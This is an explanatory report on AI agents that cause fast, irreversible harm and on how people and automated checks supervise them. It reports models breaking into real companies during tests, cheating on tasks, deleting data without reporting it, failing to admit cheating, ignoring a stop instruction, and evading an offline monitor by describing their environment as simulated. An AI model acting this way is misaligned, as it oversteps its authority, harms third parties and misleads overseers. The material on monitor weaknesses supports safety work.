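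AISI stopped every run within an hour of the first alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general network monitoring, because nothing was monitoring the evaluation itself.

Meta and Google have also confirmed incidents, reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Including OpenAI and Anthropic, four developers have had models break into real systems during tests, so a flaw in one company's training is unlikely to explain all the incidents. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) calls such cases "genie behavior", which recalls the genie of folklore who grants a wish literally, with results nobody wanted.

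### Cheating in other tests

An agent that cheats on a task usually does far less harm than one that breaks into a company, but both can happen because the agent puts completing the task above a limit on how to do it. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives fuller results.

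| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Some of this cheating was destructive. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

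The differences between the best models may be partly chance. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too wide to be chance. This suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating, and that the choice of model matters a lot to anyone who gives an agent access to something valuable. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

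AISI also concluded that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, not only on how capable it is, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In AISI's hacking tests, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

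Clear instructions reduce unwanted actions but don't eliminate them. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three different prompts. A detailed list of forbidden actions, with a warning that cheating meant failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more often under a prompt meant to prevent cheating. Some of the remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the systems that ran the test, which could do more damage.

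Asking an agent whether it has cheated is not a reliable check. AISI found that models often failed to acknowledge cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

Cheating can also spread between agents, much as one agent's discovery drew hundreds of others into the attack on Hugging Face. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Someone who catches one agent cheating may therefore be too late to stop the others, even if they reject its work immediately.

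### How far the tests apply to ordinary use

This evidence may show that an agent can do harm without a hostile goal. Claude broke into companies, and AISI's agent deceived a stranger, because they kept pursuing a task after they should have stopped. Many fears about AI, including Bostrom's treacherous turn, involve a system with long-term plans of its own. These incidents involved no such plans, so developers cannot rule out harm by showing that a model has none.

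The tests may instead have been too artificial to reveal much about ordinary agents. Testers told the models to hack and switched off the filters that would normally prevent it. Some tasks were impossible, and the prompts gave false information or set no limits. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and its tests suggest that its product safeguards would have blocked most of it.

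The figures partly support this second reading. In its first search, Anthropic checked 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found harmful break-ins in six, or about one in 23,500. In the simulation, which combined an impossible task with unclear limits, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The runs in the first search involved various models and tasks, so the two rates are not strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that circumstances matter a great deal. The 82% figure is therefore not a reasonable estimate for an agent doing routine work, such as tidying a customer database.

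Ordinary work can also produce such circumstances. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had run into a login problem and looked for a way around it instead of giving up. Models also tried to leave their sandboxes in Anthropic's software engineering scenarios, which had nothing to do with hacking. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents in everyday use that sometimes convince AI reviewers that unfinished work is complete.

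Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about agents from public posts. An AI system classed 622 of them as involving destructive actions and 121 as causing irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified these reports, some probably describe simple mistakes, and people seldom post about an agent that behaved well. Users regularly complain of such behaviour outside tests, but these reports can't be used to estimate how common it is.

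The tests also involved the real world, contrary to the second reading. Claude entered real companies, and AISI's agent tried to deceive a real maintainer. Developers run evaluations many thousands of times, often on their most capable models and with the fewest safeguards, so agents can do serious damage during testing too.

For products with their safeguards on, the risk from misaligned reasoning depends on how often an agent with access to something it should leave alone faces a task it cannot complete and sees no acceptable way to give up. Anthropic says it does not know how often this happens. The re-runs suggest that the last condition is the easiest to remove, since the research model abandoned its broken task every time it had permission to.

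## How closely people supervise agents in practice

OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations during tests that nobody was monitoring properly. Ordinary users might supervise agents more closely, since they often have the agent on their own screen and can approve its actions one by one or interrupt it. The best data on how they supervise agents come from Anthropic, which sells one of the most widely used coding agents.

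### Anthropic's two sources of data

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on two sources. The first is Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions, but it is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software work. The second is Anthropic's public API, through which thousands of customers run their own agents on Claude. The API covers a much wider range of work, but Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same session, so the researchers studied a sample of 998,481 tool calls individually.

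Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the conversations, so Claude judged how risky each tool call was and whether a person was involved. The researchers checked these judgements against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, so the study probably overstates how much people supervise agents.

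The study could also understate human supervision, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, in systems that Anthropic cannot see. It could overstate the danger too, since some of the riskiest calls appear to come from security tests, which threaten nobody. Sampling by tool call gives extra weight to agents that make many calls, and the study does not cover agents built on other companies' models.

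### How long agents work alone

The study measures autonomy in Claude Code by the length of a turn, which is the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly.

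Claude Code's default settings at the time required users to approve each action, but users could switch to full auto-approval. New users, those with fewer than 50 sessions, used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the API calls. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. People therefore seem to supervise agents less on complex tasks, which have more steps that could go wrong.

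People who intervene less are not necessarily neglecting supervision. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check. The Stanford researchers collected almost 18,000 coding sessions, mostly with Claude Code, from developers who had agreed to publish their records. These developers are early adopters and may not be typical.

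| Measure in Claude Code | Anthropic, to early 2026 | Baumann and colleagues, to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| Turns that users interrupted | 5% (new users) to 9% (experienced) | 4.5% |
| Turns in which the agent stopped to ask | More than users interrupted | About 3% |

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by August, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. That month Anthropic also began to replace manual approval with an automated check as the default on most plans, so the way of working described in the February study is already disappearing.

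### What 0.8% means at scale

In Anthropic's February study, 0.8% of the API calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. If that rate applied, an agent that made 1,000 calls would take about eight irreversible actions, and a company with 200 such agents would have about 1,600.

The average may not apply to any particular agent. Suppose, with invented figures, that coding agents make 90% of calls and 0.1% of their calls are irreversible, while agents that write to customers make the other 10% and 7.1% of theirs are irreversible. The overall rate is 0.8%, but coding agents would take one irreversible action in every 1,000 calls they make, and agents that write to customers would take 71.

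Most irreversible actions are harmless, such as sending an everyday email that can't be unsent. Some actions may look reversible in the record when they are not. For example, no one could have told from the request that deleted PocketOS's storage volume that the volume also held the ordinary backups.

We also can't combine the 0.8% with the 73% to work out how many irreversible actions nobody supervised, because people might have paid special attention to irreversible steps or approved them automatically along with everything else.

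The low figure is somewhat encouraging. If a person takes two minutes to check an action properly, checking all 1,000 would take more than 33 hours, but checking only the eight irreversible ones would take 16 minutes. Careful approval is practical if someone can identify those eight in advance. This is difficult, as Waghmare and Sufi found when they tried to sort tools by whether their effects could be undone.

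### Approval becomes a habit

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission requests. The figure in Anthropic's August article was 97%.

A high approval rate alone does not show that users have stopped reading the requests. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.9% of requests. Testing whether users are paying attention requires showing them a request they should refuse.

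Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid professional testers would refuse dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited the testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after seeing 50 or more requests.

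The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user and may have been less careful. Anthropic was also about to make its automated check the default, which gave it an interest in showing that people perform badly. But neither problem easily explains why the same kind of tester did so much worse later in a session. Simon Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that this fatigue is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe.

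Anthropic also re-examined real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly asked for. Flagged sessions are unusually likely to contain problems, so this is not the rate for ordinary work, but it shows that harmful actions do get past people who are asked to approve them.

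People examine some requests much more closely than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for a whole task, compared with 3% of individual actions. This fits Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions and found that people usually decided what to do and Claude decided how. A plan is shorter than a list of commands and easier to compare with what the user wanted. However, a sensible plan can still lead to a destructive command. The developer who lost 48,000 files could reasonably have approved a plan to replace an old copy of the project.

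### Too much to read and too little context

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising an agent weakens the abilities that supervision requires. They draw on the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operators practice and the less they know about the current situation, so they are least prepared to take over when something unusual happens. To illustrate the loss of skill, they cite an observational study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies.

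Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), fifty professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, which Anthropic had randomly assigned to favour a particular option. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Such choices often have more than one reasonable answer, so the analysts were not necessarily making mistakes, but they would have been poorly placed to notice if the agent had favoured a wrong option.

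*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers rarely watched agents work. Most didn't look at an agent's reasoning unless something prompted them to, and then they skimmed it. Long tasks make these problems worse. One developer said that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent "starts doing random things", which is also about when a person is likely to have turned their attention to something else.

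The researchers suggest a more reassuring explanation for the lack of monitoring: these developers divided their work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly. Some also checked the results carefully afterwards, including one who read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Others took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan or that code was correct because it passed its tests.

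Even a careful reader may lack the context to judge a single step an agent takes. A command to delete a folder may be safe or disastrous depending on what the folder contains, what other programs use it and what the agent did ten steps earlier. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they understood code less well when they had not written it. They also said that each time an agent corrected a mistake, they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else.

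People who run several agents at once have more to read. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarises an Anthropic study of its own workforce. By August 2026, employees' agents worked six hours for every hour that the employees did. Reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff more than half their working week. One engineer compared the job to babysitting a child who sounds equally alarmed about a juice box and a cut finger.

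The agents in that study spent about 80% of each interactive session waiting for a person to answer. They posed little danger while they waited, but the delay gives companies a strong reason to let them ask less often. Fortin's employer sells software for managing agents, so it benefits if readers see the delay as a problem.

In reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They propose giving reviewers breaks, rotating them, and planting known errors to test whether reviewers still notice, much as Anthropic did with its testers. They have not shown how well these measures would work for agents.

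### Whether watching can replace approval

Experienced users approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that they are actively monitoring the agent, not that they have given up supervising. In its view, people need to be able to step in when it matters, and rules that require approval for every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

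In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a proposed system for supervising coding agents, 11 of 21 experienced users preferred to check in at key milestones, and two more wanted to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

The rise in interruptions is weak evidence of vigilance, though. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, but users who have turned approval off can only interrupt, so interruptions would rise even if both were equally attentive. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. When Claude classified interruptions by reason, 32% were made to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were made because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Neither category measures how often someone stopped a harmful action.

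A simpler objection to human supervision is that watching cannot prevent an action that finishes in seconds. Suppose a user glances at an agent's screen every five minutes, and at a random moment the agent starts a deletion that takes nine seconds, as the one at PocketOS did. The chance that the user looks during those nine seconds is 9 in 300, or 3%. The user would then have to understand what they saw and stop it in the time left.

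Baumann and colleagues' data suggest that most correction comes late. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns but objected to the agent's work after about 46%. These later objections can help improve unreleased code, but by then any deletion or email has already taken effect.

A person supervising an agent also needs a reliable way to stop it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete from her inbox and to do nothing until she agreed. It began deleting emails without waiting for her approval. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she told it to stop from her phone, but it carried on until she ran to the computer it was using. The same agent had behaved well for weeks on a smaller test inbox. Her instruction to wait had probably dropped out of the text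 the model was working from because the real inbox was so large.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general problem with intervening in response to what an agent does. If people check every action, they lose the benefit of having an agent, but if they look only for overall patterns, they may see the harm too late. The paper recommends that people set limits before the agent starts, including the conditions under which it must hand a decision back to them.

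### Agents that stop to ask

An agent that pauses when unsure gives people time to intervene without requiring them to watch. In Anthropic's February study, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 35% of its pauses were to offer a choice between approaches, 12% to request missing credentials or access, and 11% to get approval before acting.

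Baumann and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with Claude Code asking for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. The researchers were surprised by the gap and did not explain it. The two studies cover different users and periods, and may not have counted the same things as questions.

Neither study shows whether the agent stops at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions and miss necessary ones, and that product features may account for some of the pauses. To settle this, researchers would need to know when the agent should have asked and count how often it did. SmarterArticles describes an experiment that comes closer to doing this. Researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon ran thousands of tests and found that agents went beyond the authority users had given them in 19.2% of cases.

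Training an agent to ask when it is uncertain may prevent some errors, such as the PocketOS agent's wrong guess. But an agent is unlikely to ask about a mistake it does not recognise, such as deleting the wrong folder when it is confident it has the right one.

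## Automatic limits, delays and recovery

People often miss a harmful action, and some actions finish before anyone could react. A company can rely less on quick reactions by having someone decide in advance what an agent may do, how fast it may do it and how the company will repair any damage. Software then enforces the limits while the agent works. Stock exchanges took the same approach with automatic trading halts.

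### What each safeguard changes

Each common safeguard changes a different part of the comparison between response time and time to irreversible harm, or of the loss formula.

| Safeguard | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Lowers the total at stake | Someone has to set them for each task |
| Rate limit | Slows the damage | Legitimate work takes longer |
| Forced delay, or approval for irreversible actions | Widens the intervention window | Urgent work has to wait |
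| Automatic blocking | Shortens the response time | Some harmless actions fail |
| Backups and rollback | Make a permanent loss temporary | Newer work may disappear in the repair |

Permissions, rate limits and backups work even if nobody recognises an action as harmful while it happens. A delay helps only if someone recognises the harm before the delay ends, and automatic blocking helps only if the software detects the harm immediately.

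In the earlier example, an agent deleted 204,000 of a company's 600,000 customer records in the 17 minutes before staff stopped it. With every safeguard in place, the same deletion might go as follows:

1. The company has given the agent access only to the 50,000 records it needs for this task, so the other 550,000 are safe.
2. An automatic check compares the request with what the user asked for. Suppose it makes a mistake and allows the deletion.
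3. Large deletions need a person's approval, but an employee who has approved dozens of requests that day approves this one without reading it.
4. A rate limit holds the agent to 10 deletions a second instead of 200. Staff still take 17 minutes to stop it, by which time it has deleted 10,200 records.
5. The database hides deleted records at once but erases them only after 48 hours, so staff can restore all 10,200.
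6. If nobody had noticed for a week, the company could still have used a backup stored where the agent could not reach it, and re-entered any later changes.

The check and the employee both failed, but the company lost no records permanently. The rate limit would slow legitimate work, making a clean-up of 30,000 duplicates take 50 minutes instead of two and a half.

The same safeguards would help less if the agent published the records, because a backup cannot undo disclosure. Narrow access and the rate limit would reduce the number of records published, and a delay before publication might give someone time to cancel it.

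Permissions also depend on people foreseeing how an agent might use its access. In its account of how it contains Claude, Anthropic writes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, including ways that nobody thought to forbid.

### What an undo button can restore

*Parallax* (2026) describes a system that automatically saves a copy of whatever an agent is about to delete, overwrite or reconfigure. If someone later finds that the action was harmful, the system can restore the copy. It cannot guarantee to reverse effects outside the system, such as a message that someone has already received.

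A user who thinks everything can be undone may let an agent take more risks. *Task-State Governance* (2026) therefore proposes an undo feature that shows in advance which steps it would reverse and clearly marks those it cannot.

Even a complete repair may come too late to prevent harm. Waghmare and Sufi point out that an action can hurt people before anyone compensates for it, so they do not treat reversibility as a substitute for judging how severe it is. For example, a hospital can reinstate an appointment that an agent wrongly cancelled, but the patient may have missed treatment in the meantime.

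### The action envelope

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes a way to decide which actions need human approval. An accountable person sets an "action envelope", which defines the kinds of action a machine may take at its own speed and the limits on them. The organisation must be able to reverse every action in the envelope within a time it can tolerate. The machine takes these actions immediately, and people check a sample afterwards. Any other action waits for approval, and if it cannot wait, the machine may not take it.

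Ghanem's proposal concerns software security, where some attacks move too fast for a person to approve each response. It sorts actions by how severe an error would be, how easily people could reverse it, how urgent the action is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the action. Reversibility matters most, because an error that people can reverse does temporary rather than lasting harm.

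| Action | Most freedom the machine may have | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking security alerts | Acts alone | The ranking changes nothing else |
| Blocking a suspicious source of traffic | Acts within the envelope | The block expires automatically |
| Disconnecting a live server | Acts within the envelope | Automatic restoration exists and staff have tested it; otherwise a person approves |
| Changing the code that controls logins | Acts after approval | The reviewer forms a view before seeing the AI's reasoning |
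| Changing the envelope | None | A person always decides |

To measure urgency, Ghanem divides the time available for a decision by the time a competent person needs to make it. If a company has 30 seconds to respond to a server leaking data, but a proper review takes five minutes, the ratio is 0.1. Approval is then impossible, so the company must either put the action in the envelope or forbid it.

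In a conceptual paper, Ghanem predicts that when an agent takes many actions, people will catch more errors by checking a sample from a well-designed envelope than by approving every action. Nobody has tested this directly, but it fits the finding that Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands the more requests they saw.

Some proposed systems apply similar rules automatically. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security system that can take only reversible steps on its own and must prepare a way to reverse each one. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) instead gives each possible repair a score:

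*confidence = 1 − (reach ÷ largest reach) × (1 − reversibility)*

Here, reach is how much of the system the action could affect, and the largest reach is the highest value among the repairs being considered. Reversibility runs from 0 to 1. The system acts alone if the score is at least 0.6 and otherwise refers the decision to a person.

Restarting a server has a reversibility of 0.1. A restart that would affect 10 services scores 0.55 and needs approval if the most far-reaching alternative would affect 20. If that alternative would affect 40, the same restart scores about 0.78 and goes ahead automatically, although it is no safer. A fixed limit on reach would avoid this inconsistency.

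Any envelope also depends on people correctly judging which actions they can reverse. At PocketOS, deleting a storage volume also deleted its ordinary backups. An envelope that treated deleting a volume as recoverable would have allowed that deletion.

### Auto mode's error rates

Claude Code's auto mode, the automated check that Anthropic began to make the default in August 2026, works partly like an action envelope. It lets Claude edit files inside the user's project without a check because the user can review the changes through version control. That review is possible only if the project's history survives, and the script that deleted 48,000 files also damaged the history.

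In auto mode, a second AI model reviews most riskier actions, such as running commands, and allows or blocks each one before it takes effect. In an example from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program), and the agent tried to delete branches on a remote server. Auto mode is designed to block this because the request was vague and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

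The check begins with a fast, cautious filter. The model then reasons more carefully about anything the filter flags. Anthropic published error rates for the filter alone and for the whole check.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Whole check |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

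Suppose that 100,000 actions reach the check and 100 of them are dangerous. At these rates, the whole check would miss 17 dangerous actions and block about 400 harmless ones. The filter alone would miss only about seven dangerous actions but block about 8,500 harmless ones.

The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The test also included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so it left out any harmful actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

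Anthropic's paid testers did much worse, approving about 86% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, while the 52 real cases included subtler ones, so the testers probably didn't do worse because their task was harder. Even so, Anthropic writes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and that it should not replace careful review on high-stakes infrastructure.

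The session normally continues after a block. The agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code stops the agent and asks a person. If no person is available, the program ends.

### Cursor's figures

Cursor, whose agent deleted PocketOS's database, has introduced a similar check called Auto-review and made it the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of conversations include at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked.

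These figures show that Auto-review rarely interrupts users, but they don't measure how well it protects people, since a check that allowed everything would never interrupt anyone. Cursor tested its check on 6,122 labelled examples from about 12 hours of its employees' work, and on artificial cases in which an agent might read secrets or touch live data. It has not published the share of dangerous actions that the check missed.

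The developers also ran the same cases repeatedly to see whether the check gave consistent answers. If it allowed an action six times and blocked it four, they usually found that its instructions were unclear and tightened them.

### Testing monitors on the Claude break-ins

Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since built a live monitor for its tests. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the monitor blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

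Anthropic later checked whether live monitoring of this kind would have caught the break-ins. It found that the monitoring reliably detected the models' behaviour, but gave no error rate. Anthropic had built the monitor after learning of the first three break-ins, so those cases are an easier test than an unfamiliar kind of failure would be.

Anthropic also tested auto mode and an offline monitor, which reviews records of actions after they have happened. It had not designed either system specifically for such break-ins. The tests covered three of the four incidents.

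| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions and would probably have missed the incident |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack and would have caught it |
| Internal research model | 7% | Would have caught it, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused |

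The offline monitor missed the most serious case because it treated the actions as permitted after reading Mythos 5's reasoning, which described the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. Auto mode never reads the agent's reasoning, partly so that the agent cannot persuade it.

Reading the reasoning sometimes helped, however. The research model's actions looked much like an ordinary hacking exercise, and its written reasoning provided the evidence the offline monitor needed. The two kinds of monitor had different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use both. Only live blocking could have prevented the first harmful action, because the offline monitor checks actions after they happen.

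In a small number of re-runs, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after being blocked, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Anthropic expects auto mode would have stopped both attacks, but did too few re-runs to measure how often Mythos 5 would have succeeded.

### When one AI checks another

Auto mode and the offline monitor both used Claude models to check other Claude models. If the agent and the checker find the same situations difficult, the checker may fail just when it is needed. Ghanem expresses the chance that a bad action gets through as:

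*agent's average error rate × checker's average miss rate + covariance*

The covariance measures how much the agent and its checker tend to fail in the same situations. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are clear and half are ambiguous. The agent makes no errors on clear tasks and errs on 2% of ambiguous ones. Its checker would catch every error on a clear task but misses 20% of errors on ambiguous ones. One task in 500 will then go wrong unnoticed. Multiplying the average rates, 1% and 10%, would give only one in 1,000, because it ignores the fact that all the errors occur where the checker is weakest.

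Ghanem argues that models with similar training are especially likely to share such weaknesses. In one experiment the paper cites, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents write 48 versions of a program. Taking a majority vote among three versions reduced average failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment, combining five versions produced less than half the improvement expected if the versions had failed independently. These experiments tested code, not the approval of agents' actions, but they suggest that adding a second model reduces errors less than multiplying the two models' error rates would imply.

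A fixed rule, such as a limit on how many records an agent may delete, can stop harmful actions that a model fails to recognize as harmful. But it covers only the dangers its author anticipated, and it applies whether or not the user wanted the deletion.

### False alarms and the cost of a halt

People may switch off a check that interrupts them too often. Anthropic does not use auto mode in its cybersecurity tests, because it raises too many alarms there. The same is true of the filters that block hacking in its products. The three break-ins happened during these tests, and one of those filters would have stopped each of them.

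People may also dismiss correct warnings. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks, its reviewers mistook some of the warnings for false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer.

Halting a system can itself cause damage. A security program might disconnect a server that appears to have an intruder when that server is the network's only working DNS server, which translates names such as website addresses into the numbers computers use. Many other services would then fail. *SENTINEL-RL* proposes testing each response on a simulated copy of the network first. This takes time and works only if the copy is accurate, but it lets operators find out what depends on a machine before they disconnect it. Ghanem also recommends regular drills that measure how long a halt takes.

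### Rules that require a means of stopping

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, intervene in them and halt them, and that they can remain aware of automation bias. A stop button alone would do little against a fast agent, since nobody could press it in time to prevent a nine-second deletion. A company would also need approval steps or automatic limits.

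Whether Article 14 covers an agent depends on what the agent does. The Act does not define "agent", but its definition of an AI system includes agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* classes an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but lists no high-risk rule for an ordinary coding agent. Article 14 would therefore probably not cover agents like those that deleted data at SaaStr and PocketOS.

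Companies whose agents are covered have had little guidance on how to comply. By early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published none specifically on agents, and the technical standard for human oversight was still a draft. The same paper concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour changes over time in ways nobody can trace.

In May 2026, researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore to discuss how to manage agents. The resulting report, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets out ten non-binding principles, including narrow permissions, human oversight and the ability to interrupt an agent. The contributors wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

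Microsoft wants to build similar limits into its models through training. In September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, whose overriding aim is to keep people in meaningful control of AI. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, reports that the draft bars the company's models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. The company plans to publish a revised version after a public consultation and use it to guide its models from 2027.

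The draft also requires models to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). If training made models follow that rule reliably, it would address a cause of several break-ins, in which a model kept trying to finish a task it could not complete legitimately. Microsoft has not yet shown that training can do this, and an agent that misidentifies a live database as a test copy could still delete it without detecting that any rule applied.

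## Whether fast harm could become catastrophic

In the agent failures described so far, companies lost data, money and secrets. None caused mass harm, such as many deaths or a long breakdown of services that a whole country needs. Several other things must also go wrong before a fast failure causes harm on that scale, and each gives people another chance to prevent it.

A disaster could kill millions of people without leading to any of the three permanent outcomes that Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish. In extinction, no people are left. In irreversible collapse, people may survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people lose their influence over civilisation's long-term direction and have no realistic way to regain it.

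### Four conditions for mass harm

An agent's fast action is likely to cause mass harm only if four conditions hold together:

- **Access:** the agent can affect systems that many people depend on.
- **Reach:** it can act in many places at once, or the damage spreads from one place to others.
- **Persistence:** the damage continues after people stop the agent.
- **Failed recovery:** people cannot restore what they lost before its absence does serious harm.

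Earlier cases met some of these conditions, but not all four on a large scale.

| Case | Access | Reach | Persistence | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | The US stock market | Many trading venues | Slight | Most prices recovered the same afternoon |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Bookings at car rental firms | One database | The data stayed unavailable | Railway restored the data within days |
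| Hugging Face, 2026 | A service that many AI developers use | Hundreds of agents, several services | Outsiders had obtained private code | The company rebuilt its machines but could not undo the disclosure |

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes another case that met the first condition. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, which runs software for many other companies, was repairing a routine fault. It decided that the most efficient solution was to delete the live system and rebuild it, and doing so caused a 13-hour outage. Most organisations can manage without a supplier for 13 hours but might not manage for a month, so the severity of an outage often depends on the fourth condition.

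The first condition depends on how people deploy an agent. Bengio and colleagues divide it into the importance of the surrounding systems, the channels through which the agent can act, and the actions it has permission to take. If an agent that only reads measurements from a power grid later gets permission to operate the switches, it could do far more damage, even though the model is no more capable.

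### The slowest step

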